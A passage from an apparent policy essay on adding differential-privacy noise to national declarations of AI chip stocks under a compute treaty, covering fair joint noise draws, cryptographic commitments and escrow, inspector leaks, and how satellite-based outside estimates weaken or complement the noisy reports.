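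The state could avoid an alarm without inventing an error if it could draw errors in private and discard those it disliked. With a standard deviation of 25,000 and an alarm line at 1,041,000, a country that held 1,082,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of escaping an alarm with one draw. With 60 draws, it would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one result below the line. An audit of the random number generator would find nothing wrong, because the published error would be a genuine output of an approved generator.

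### When many reporters add their own noise

Technology companies have faced a version of this problem when collecting data from users' devices. In local differential privacy, each device adds noise to its own answer before sending it, so the company never sees the true answers. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) showed that dishonest users can distort the results far more by faking the noisy messages than by lying about their data.

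Their simplest example is a yes-or-no question in which each device sends the true answer 55 per cent of the time and the opposite answer 45 per cent of the time. About 55 per cent of the messages would be yes if every true answer were yes, and about 45 per cent if every true answer were no. The collector has to scale this ten-point range to cover everything from 0 to 100 per cent, which multiplies the effect of each message by ten. If 1 per cent of users lied about their answers but randomised honestly, they could shift the estimate by about one percentage point, but they could shift it by ten if they switched their messages from no to yes.

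Stronger privacy makes the attack more powerful, and so does a longer list of possible answers. Cheu and colleagues proved that every protocol of this kind has the problem if each user sends a single message and the results are reasonably accurate. The collector cannot tell manipulated messages from honest messages about different data.

The multiplication does not apply to a single state that adds noise to its own total. The Verifier reads the published figure as it stands, so a fake error of −200,000 lowers it by the same amount as understating the total by 200,000. A count can expose a false total, but a fake error may have an innocent explanation.

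Cheu and colleagues suggest enforcing honest randomisation, for instance with software that proves which program a device is running. Rival states could hardly rely on this if, as Cankaya assumes, neither side can trust the other's chips even after inspecting them. Cheu and colleagues also recommend cryptography that produces the same result as a trusted office without requiring one.

### Three ways to draw the noise

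A treaty could let the state draw the noise, give the job to an inspectorate, or have the state and the Verifier draw it together.

| Who draws the noise | Who outside the state sees the exact total | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Nobody | The state's honesty about both the total and the error |
| An inspectorate | The inspectorate | The inspectorate's secrecy and impartiality |
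| The state and the Verifier jointly | Nobody | The cryptography, and the state's honesty about the total |

An inspectorate that sees the exact total can compare it directly with the limit, so the ceiling on detection applies only to those who rely on the noisy report. But the inspectorate could leak the total, and if it also draws the noise and favours one side, it could choose an error that puts a compliant state above the alarm line.

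The inspectorate's software is another risk. Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, warn that someone who tampered with a differential privacy program could greatly weaken its protection in a way no outside test could detect. So a state would be unwise to let a rival write the program that protects its total.

Drawing the noise jointly avoids most of these problems because each side can run its own software on its own machines. An inspectorate that already knew the exact total could also use a joint draw to show that it had not chosen the noise.

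### A joint draw, step by step

The method combines a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, as in the warhead declarations described earlier. A zero-knowledge proof shows a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the invented country, a simplified version using noise with a standard deviation of 25,000 could work as follows.

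1. The state takes its true total of 1,000,000 and picks a secret number between 0 and 999 at random, say 731. It sends the Verifier a commitment to both values.
2. The Verifier picks its own random number, say 594, and sends it to the state openly.
3. The state adds 731 and 594 to get 1,325 and keeps the last three digits, 325. A table in the treaty converts every number from 0 to 999 into an error. The number 325 stands for the point on the bell curve with 32.5 per cent of errors below it, which is about −11,300.
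4. The state publishes 988,700. It also gives a zero-knowledge proof that this figure equals the committed total plus the error that the table assigns to the committed number and 594.
5. The Verifier checks the proof and accepts the figure.

A real protocol would use far larger numbers, so that the error was not limited to 1,000 values.

The Verifier's random number makes every error in the table equally likely, whatever number the state commits to. The Verifier knows its own number, 594, and the published figure, but it cannot work out the error without the state's number, 731. The draw is fair if either side picks its number honestly, and the total stays hidden as long as the state's number is random and secret.

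The order of the first two steps is essential. If the state saw the 594 first, it could choose 431 as its "secret" number, so that the sum ended in 025 and the error was about −49,000. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) proves that whenever the collector sends its random value first and the reporter can calculate the result before replying, the reporter can keep trying secret values until it gets a result it likes, with a valid proof for every attempt. The paper's protocol requires the reporter to commit first and to prove that it knows what the commitment contains.

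A compute treaty could take the second number, the Verifier's, from a public source instead of a rival government, provided that the source released it after the state had made its commitment. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests that a state could use public random number generators in a similar way, to choose which missile silos to show to satellites.

### What the proofs cost

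Biswas and Cormode build their noise from coin tosses. The publisher commits to a long secret list and proves that every entry is a zero or a one. The publisher and the verifier then toss a public coin for each entry, and if it comes up heads, the publisher switches that entry to the other value. The noise is the number of ones in the final list, which closely follows a bell curve. The commitments can be added together without being opened, so the verifier can calculate a commitment to the true total plus the noise and check that the published figure matches it.

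In their test with 262,144 coins, the computation took about 19 seconds on an ordinary Apple computer, not counting the time to send messages. The number of ones among that many coins has a standard deviation of 256. If the invented country declared its total in units of 100 H100-equivalents, the standard deviation would be 25,600 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the noise that hides site sizes to within 25,000. Doubling the noise requires four times as many coins. The standard deviation of 158,000 in the ten-year plan would therefore take about 10 million coins and, at the same speed, about 12 minutes.

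Later methods are faster. Sun and He report that the coin method takes more than 30 minutes with ε = 0.001. In their protocol, each side contributes one random number, as in the example above, and a program expands the sum into all the random digits it needs. The protocol generates proofs 50 to about 4 million times faster than the coin method, with the largest gains where privacy is strongest. *VDDP* covers Laplace noise on whole numbers, and *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) extends verifiable noise to medians.

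Speed matters to a company that collects reports from millions of phones, but a state that reported four times a year could easily spare half an hour. Getting experts from both sides to agree on the program and check it for errors would probably take much longer.

The same tools could handle noise that is shared between reports, as in the matrix-factorisation method. If the state had committed to every random draw, the Verifier could combine the commitments with the method's weights and check that the state had not replaced an old draw.

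All these protocols assume that neither side can break the cryptography. Biswas and Cormode prove that no such protocol can guarantee both fair noise against a publisher with unlimited computing power and secrecy against a verifier with the same power. Treaty negotiators would have to decide which guarantee should still hold if a mathematical breakthrough made the cryptography breakable. Secrecy seems the better choice, because a defence ministry may want to protect a total for decades, while the proof of fairness has to hold only as long as inspectors might need to rely on the commitment.

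### A report that never arrives

In the joint protocol, the state learns its noisy figure before publishing it. It cannot change an unwelcome figure, but it could stop the protocol and blame a computer failure. Biswas and Cormode do not count this as a breach of security, because the other side can see that the state has quit and can ignore the result.

Sun and colleagues study what happens when dishonest users withhold only the reports they dislike. For three common methods of counting answers in many categories, withholding does much less damage than faking the messages. The difference grows with the square root of the number of categories, so it is small for a yes-or-no question. A treaty is in a better position than a phone company to deal with withholding, because one named state's missing report is much easier to notice than one phone's in a million.

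But the treaty would need a strict rule for failures. If the country with 1,082,000 could start afresh after each claimed failure, every attempt would give it another 5 per cent chance of escaping the alarm. Cankaya raises the same concern about monitoring equipment, since a cheat who can dismiss anomalies as malfunctions is harder to deter. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on an investigation that attributes each anomaly to error or malice. A simpler rule for noisy reports is that the state must resume with the same commitment and the same number from the Verifier, so that it can produce only the figure it already had. A state that failed to resume by a deadline could be treated as if it had triggered an alarm.

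Another solution is to hide the result from the reporter until after the reporter has sent it. Verity, an earlier system, does this by having the reporter calculate on encrypted data. According to Sun and colleagues, a single yes-or-no report in Verity takes each side more than 20 minutes of computing, while their own protocol takes less than half a second per user. Twenty minutes would be acceptable for a quarterly declaration, but a national total would need a more complicated calculation.

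### The committed total could still be false

A joint draw proves that the noise was fair, but not that the state committed to its true total. Only inspections or independent records of chips could expose a false total.

Biswas and Cormode reduce this problem by having each person whose data enter the total publish a separate commitment, which forces the publisher to use everyone's data unaltered. In the invented country, the eight operators could do the same, which would stop a ministry from changing their figures on its own. This would not help in Cankaya's worst case, where a government and all its domestic companies work together to deceive the Verifier. Commitments from foreign chip makers would be harder to corrupt. If they showed sales of 1,500,000 H100-equivalents to a country that had committed to 1,000,000, the country would have to account for the other 500,000.

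The commitment cannot prevent a country from lying, but it can stop the country from blaming a false total on noise. Suppose a country declares a noisy total of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and inspectors count 1,060,000. The treaty could let the inspectors require the country to open its commitment and reveal the exact total it claimed. A committed total of 1,060,000 would clear the country, but if the total was 1,000,000, noise could not explain the extra 60,000. Officials could still argue that the chips had arrived after the reporting date, so inspectors would also need delivery records.

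If the parties only needed to know whether a state complied, the state could prove in zero knowledge that its committed total was below the limit, without publishing any figure. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* proposes a similar approach for warhead inventories.

### Exact figures for inspectors, protected figures for others

If someone has to count the chips anyway, a treaty could give inspectors the exact figures and everyone else a noisy version. The IAEA already gives different readers different levels of detail. Its model safeguards agreement requires it to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. It may give its board and staff what they need for their work, but it may not pass on what it learns to other states, organisations or individuals. It can publish summaries of the nuclear material it monitors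 if the board and the states concerned agree.

Some information need not leave the country. In the United States, the operator of a nuclear site can ask that particularly sensitive information not be physically handed over to the IAEA. The NRC, which regulates these sites, requires the operator to explain its reasons in full, and weighs the operator's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA. A compute treaty could similarly let inspectors read exact site figures in a government office without taking copies.

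There could be more than two levels of access. Suppose the invented country gave other governments a total containing noise with a standard deviation of 25,000, and wanted the noise in the public total to have a standard deviation of 158,000. It should make the public figure by adding more noise, with a standard deviation of about 156,000, to the figure the governments received. A government that saw both would learn nothing extra from the public one. If the country instead drew the two errors separately, it would use a little more of its privacy budget.

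#### Opening a declaration one site at a time

A state may hesitate to give even inspectors a full list of sites at the start of an agreement that could soon collapse. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) noted that most states were still reluctant to declare their warheads. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten) later worked out a solution for North Korea, which might fear that a complete declaration would become a list of targets.

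A grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, covers the country. For each point, the state commits either to the details of a site or to the statement that there is none. It combines the commitments in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until one short fingerprint covers the whole country. At first, the state hands over only this fingerprint. It can later disclose the entry for one point, along with the few intermediate fingerprints needed to check it, without revealing anything about the others. Because empty points have entries too, the number of entries doesn't reveal the number of sites, whereas a list with one line for each warhead would reveal the number of warheads.

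Each entry can have several layers, so the state could reveal a site's location first and its contents just before an inspection. The entry also includes a random number from an outside party, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving that number. If the state declares every quarter, it can include the previous declaration's fingerprint in each new one and sign the result, which prevents it from rewriting its history.

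Inspectors check whether the declaration's entries are correct by visiting the sites that the state has opened. Philippe and colleagues note that random selection would give the other side more confidence, although North Korea might prefer to start with sites already known. If the invented country had understated one of its eight sites, inspectors who visited three at random would find the false entry 37.5 per cent of the time. A second check tests whether the declaration is complete. A rival that suspects a secret site names its coordinates, and the state must prove whether the declaration includes it. If it does, inspectors can visit later. If it doesn't, the state must accept a special inspection.

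This escrow complements noise. It delays when inspectors see the exact figures, while a noisy total can give other readers some information from the start.

### Leaks and infiltration

Any inspectorate that holds exact figures is a target for spies. A rival that recruited one well-placed official could learn a state's figures without averaging reports or attacking the cryptography, however much noise the published total contained. Cankaya lists compromised inspectors and guards among the ways a hostile Verifier could steal secrets from a data centre.

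His reply is to use teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another. The IAEA's agreements also let a state object to a particular inspector at any time, and the agency must then propose another. If a state's repeated refusals would hamper inspections, the matter goes to the agency's board. The Additional Protocol, a supplement to the agency's safeguards agreements, widened its access. According to documents collected by ACRONYM, a disarmament publisher, the agency recognised that some of the new measures could be sensitive and began updating its confidentiality rules.

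These precautions make a leak less likely, and cryptography could limit the damage from one. The invented country could commit to the size of each site separately and let a different team inspect each one. Each team would see one exact figure and report only whether its count matched the committed size. The Verifier could then add up the eight commitments without opening them and use the sum as the committed total in the joint draw. Nobody outside the country would see the exact national total, and a corrupt inspector could reveal the size of only one site.

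That would help considerably if a state mainly wants to protect its total. It would help much less if a ministry wants to hide the existence of the 25,000 site in the North, because inspectors would have to know where the site was. The ministry could leave that entry unopened for years, but until it was opened, the Verifier would have to rely on the state's own account of what the site contained.

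## What noise still protects when outsiders can estimate the figure

Noise in a declaration can protect only what outside estimates leave uncertain. Large data centres are easy to spot, and researchers with no access to government inventories already publish estimates of how many chips these sites hold. Even if a ministry kept its entry sealed for years, satellite images could still reveal the figure.

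### What open sources can find

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has found the sites that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, and has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the world total at 20 million H100-equivalents.

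The database began with 13 sites in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and now has 99. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that it covered 45 per cent of the world's AI compute on 6 November 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. The world total is also rising fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

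To estimate the size of a site, the analysts start with news reports, permits and satellite images. They look for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and divide by an allowance for overheads to get the power available to the computers. They then convert this power into H100-equivalents, usually by assuming that the site holds whichever chips its owner was buying a quarter earlier.

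At a Google building in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly matching a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the invented country's largest site, which has 400,000 H100-equivalents, errors within that factor could produce estimates from about 286,000 to 560,000, even if the analysts guessed the type of chip correctly.

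This accuracy corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 26 per cent for each site. If the errors at the invented country's eight sites were independent, the standard deviation for the national total would be about 130,000. A flaw in the cooling model would affect several sites at once and increase the standard deviation of the total. But a rival may have better sources than the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a private model that SemiAnalysis sells to companies, and intelligence agencies can also use intercepted messages and informants.

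### Small sites, hidden sites and unclear owners

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that size can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that would look out of place on such a small building. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a site of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

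The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this does not establish the smallest site anyone could detect. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

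All eight of the invented country's sites are large enough for a satellite to find if the state does nothing to hide them. Five, including all three government sites, are small enough that the state might be able to hide them.

Finding a building also does not show who uses it. Epoch AI notes that AI companies' deals to rent computing power are often secret. A rival might therefore mistake the 25,000 site in the North for a commercial one, until the country published a table with a separate figure for government sites.

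National totals are especially uncertain when chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and puts the share that has reached China since 2022 at about 10 per cent, while ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about an eighth. These figures measure different things, but a rival who had to choose among them would be unsure of China's total by a factor of two. The estimate for smuggled chips alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a range wider than the invented country's entire stock.

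### What the guarantee means for an informed observer

Differential privacy limits how much a report can add to what an observer already knows, so the observer's final certainty also depends on their prior knowledge. With ε = 1, the limit of 73 per cent certainty applies only to an observer who starts with even odds. An observer who was already 90 per cent sure from satellite images that a site exists could reach 96 per cent, and one who was 99 per cent sure could reach 99.6 per cent. The guarantee still holds in the last case, but the noise protects very little because the observer was nearly certain before reading the report.

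The same holds for Gaussian noise. With μ = 1, an observer who is already 90 per cent sure that the site exists will be right 90.1 per cent of the time after seeing the report. The report does the state almost no harm, but a minister told that the site was "protected" might feel misled.

### Combining two estimates

An observer with both a noisy report and an outside estimate can do better than with either alone. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best way to combine them is an average that weights each by one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The standard deviation of the result is

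σ₁ × σ₂ ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose an observer combines a reported figure that has a standard deviation of 25,000 with an outside estimate that has one of 50,000. The report gets 80 per cent of the weight and the outside estimate 20 per cent. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 22,400, less than half that of the outside estimate alone. If the outside estimate has a standard deviation of only 10,000, it gets 86 per cent of the weight and the combined standard deviation is about 9,300, so the report adds very little.

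Noise therefore hides little of a state's total from a well-informed rival. Using only an estimate with a standard error of 10,000, a rival could tell a total of 1,000,000 from one of 1,025,000 about 89 per cent of the time, and adding the noisy report would raise this only to 91 per cent. If the estimate's standard error were 50,000, the report would help more, raising the rival's success rate from 60 to 71 per cent.

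Outside estimates can restore some of the detection power that a Verifier loses to noise. The next table uses the same test as before, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 95 per cent detection rate.

| Invented country, standard deviation of outside estimate | Smallest detectable excess, outside estimate alone | With a report, σ = 25,000 | With a report, σ = 158,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside estimate | – | 82,000 | 520,000 |
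| 130,000 | 428,000 | 81,000 | 330,000 |
| 50,000 | 164,000 | 74,000 | 157,000 |
| 10,000 | 33,000 | 31,000 | 33,000 |

An estimate as rough as the public ones would add little to the more accurate report, but it would add considerably to a report with the larger noise of the ten-year plan. An estimate accurate to 10,000, or 1 per cent, would make either report almost redundant. No published method comes close to that accuracy for a whole country, although a complete set of sales records might.

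#### When the outside estimate is biased

The formula fails if the outside estimate is wrong in a consistent direction. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that stale data on the cloud company Oracle had inflated the estimated world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents (around 5 per cent). A proportionate error for the invented country would be 50,000. If the Verifier combined an estimate containing that error with the report, believing the estimate accurate to within 10,000, it would flag the country more than 99 per cent of the time, although the country is exactly at the limit. Differing definitions can also cause bias. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to H100-equivalents by their speed at 8-bit precision, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses 16-bit.

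An estimate based on visible sites is too low if some sites are hidden. Suppose the invented country added a concealed site of 100,000 but gave the office its true total. A Verifier using only the noisy report, with a standard deviation of 25,000, would detect the breach 99 per cent of the time. If it averaged the report with an outside estimate that missed the site, and wrongly trusted that estimate to within 10,000, it would detect the breach only 44 per cent of the time. It would do better to compare the two figures first, because a gap of 100,000 would be almost four standard deviations, a good reason to look for another site.

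#### When the outside estimate depends on the declaration

Many outside estimates rely partly on information from the people they are meant to check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts used satellite images to judge when each building opened, partly from coloured blurs over the spinning fans of its cooling towers. But they also multiplied the buildings' capacity by the reported share of the area's racks in use, about 76 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* bases its estimate for OpenAI on the company's own account of how much power its computers use.

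A government that gave the office a false total could make its companies publish matching accounts, and an estimate built on those accounts would appear to confirm the declaration. Even if nobody lied, a Verifier could count the same information twice. If an analyst copied the noisy total and the Verifier treated the copy as independent, the Verifier would calculate a standard deviation of 17,700 when the correct figure was 25,000. It would then set the alarm line too low, and its false-alarm rate would be 12 per cent instead of 5.

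Records from other countries are harder for a state to control. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Epoch AI also estimated smuggling in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of their resale in China. The two estimates overlap substantially, but Epoch AI notes that some sources cover both stages for the same chips, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the sources were separate. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information as "less robust" supplements to their main verification methods. That classification seems right for a test that could lead to an accusation.

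### Is noise pointless for large sites?

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data centre in the database, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the invented treaty would allow a whole country. No amount of noise could make its existence secret again. The invented country would also be unwise to add noise with a standard deviation of 566,000 to its national total to hide a site of 400,000 H100-equivalents that is visible from above. It would gain almost no secrecy, and the report would lose most of its value as evidence of compliance.

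Outsiders can detect a large site much more easily than they can estimate its size. With errors of 26 per cent, their estimate of the combined size of the three commercial sites in the North would have a standard deviation of about 110,000. A declared figure with noise of 25,000 would be more than four times as accurate, so it would still reveal a good deal about these sites. An exact figure would reveal everything that outsiders had failed to find out.

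Exact figures could also help outsiders estimate other sites. Epoch AI tuned its cooling model with reference data, but could check it against a true cooling capacity in only two cases. Eight exact site figures from a government would let analysts correct how they estimate power from cooling and chips from power, and then apply the improved model to undeclared sites.

Noise also leaves a government some room to dispute the exact size of a site, though not the existence of a building visible from space. A government can dismiss an outside estimate by claiming, for example, that half the racks are empty, but it cannot easily dismiss its own exact declaration. A rival could also quote that declaration in public without revealing what its spies had found.

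Noise in the national total can also protect a small hidden site, and this protection matters more when the large sites are visible. A rival that knows the total can subtract its estimates for the sites it has found to see whether anything is left. In the invented country, a rival looking for the 25,000 site in the North would subtract its estimates for the other seven sites. The table shows how often the rival would guess correctly whether the site exists if it started with even odds.

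| Invented country, standard deviation of the rival's estimate for the other seven sites | Correct guesses if the total is exact | Correct guesses if the total has noise of 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 54% | 54% |
| 50,000 | 60% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 68% |
| 0 | 100% | 69% |

Noise adds almost no protection for a hidden site against a rival with only rough estimates, because the errors in those estimates already hide it. The noise matters more as the rival's inventory of the visible sites improves.

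The Verifier has the same difficulty as the rival, because noise best protects the small sites, concealed sites and sites with unclear owners that the Verifier most needs help to find. Satellite images and company accounts are least likely to reveal these sites, since a state that wanted to break the limit would put its extra chips where outsiders were least likely to look.
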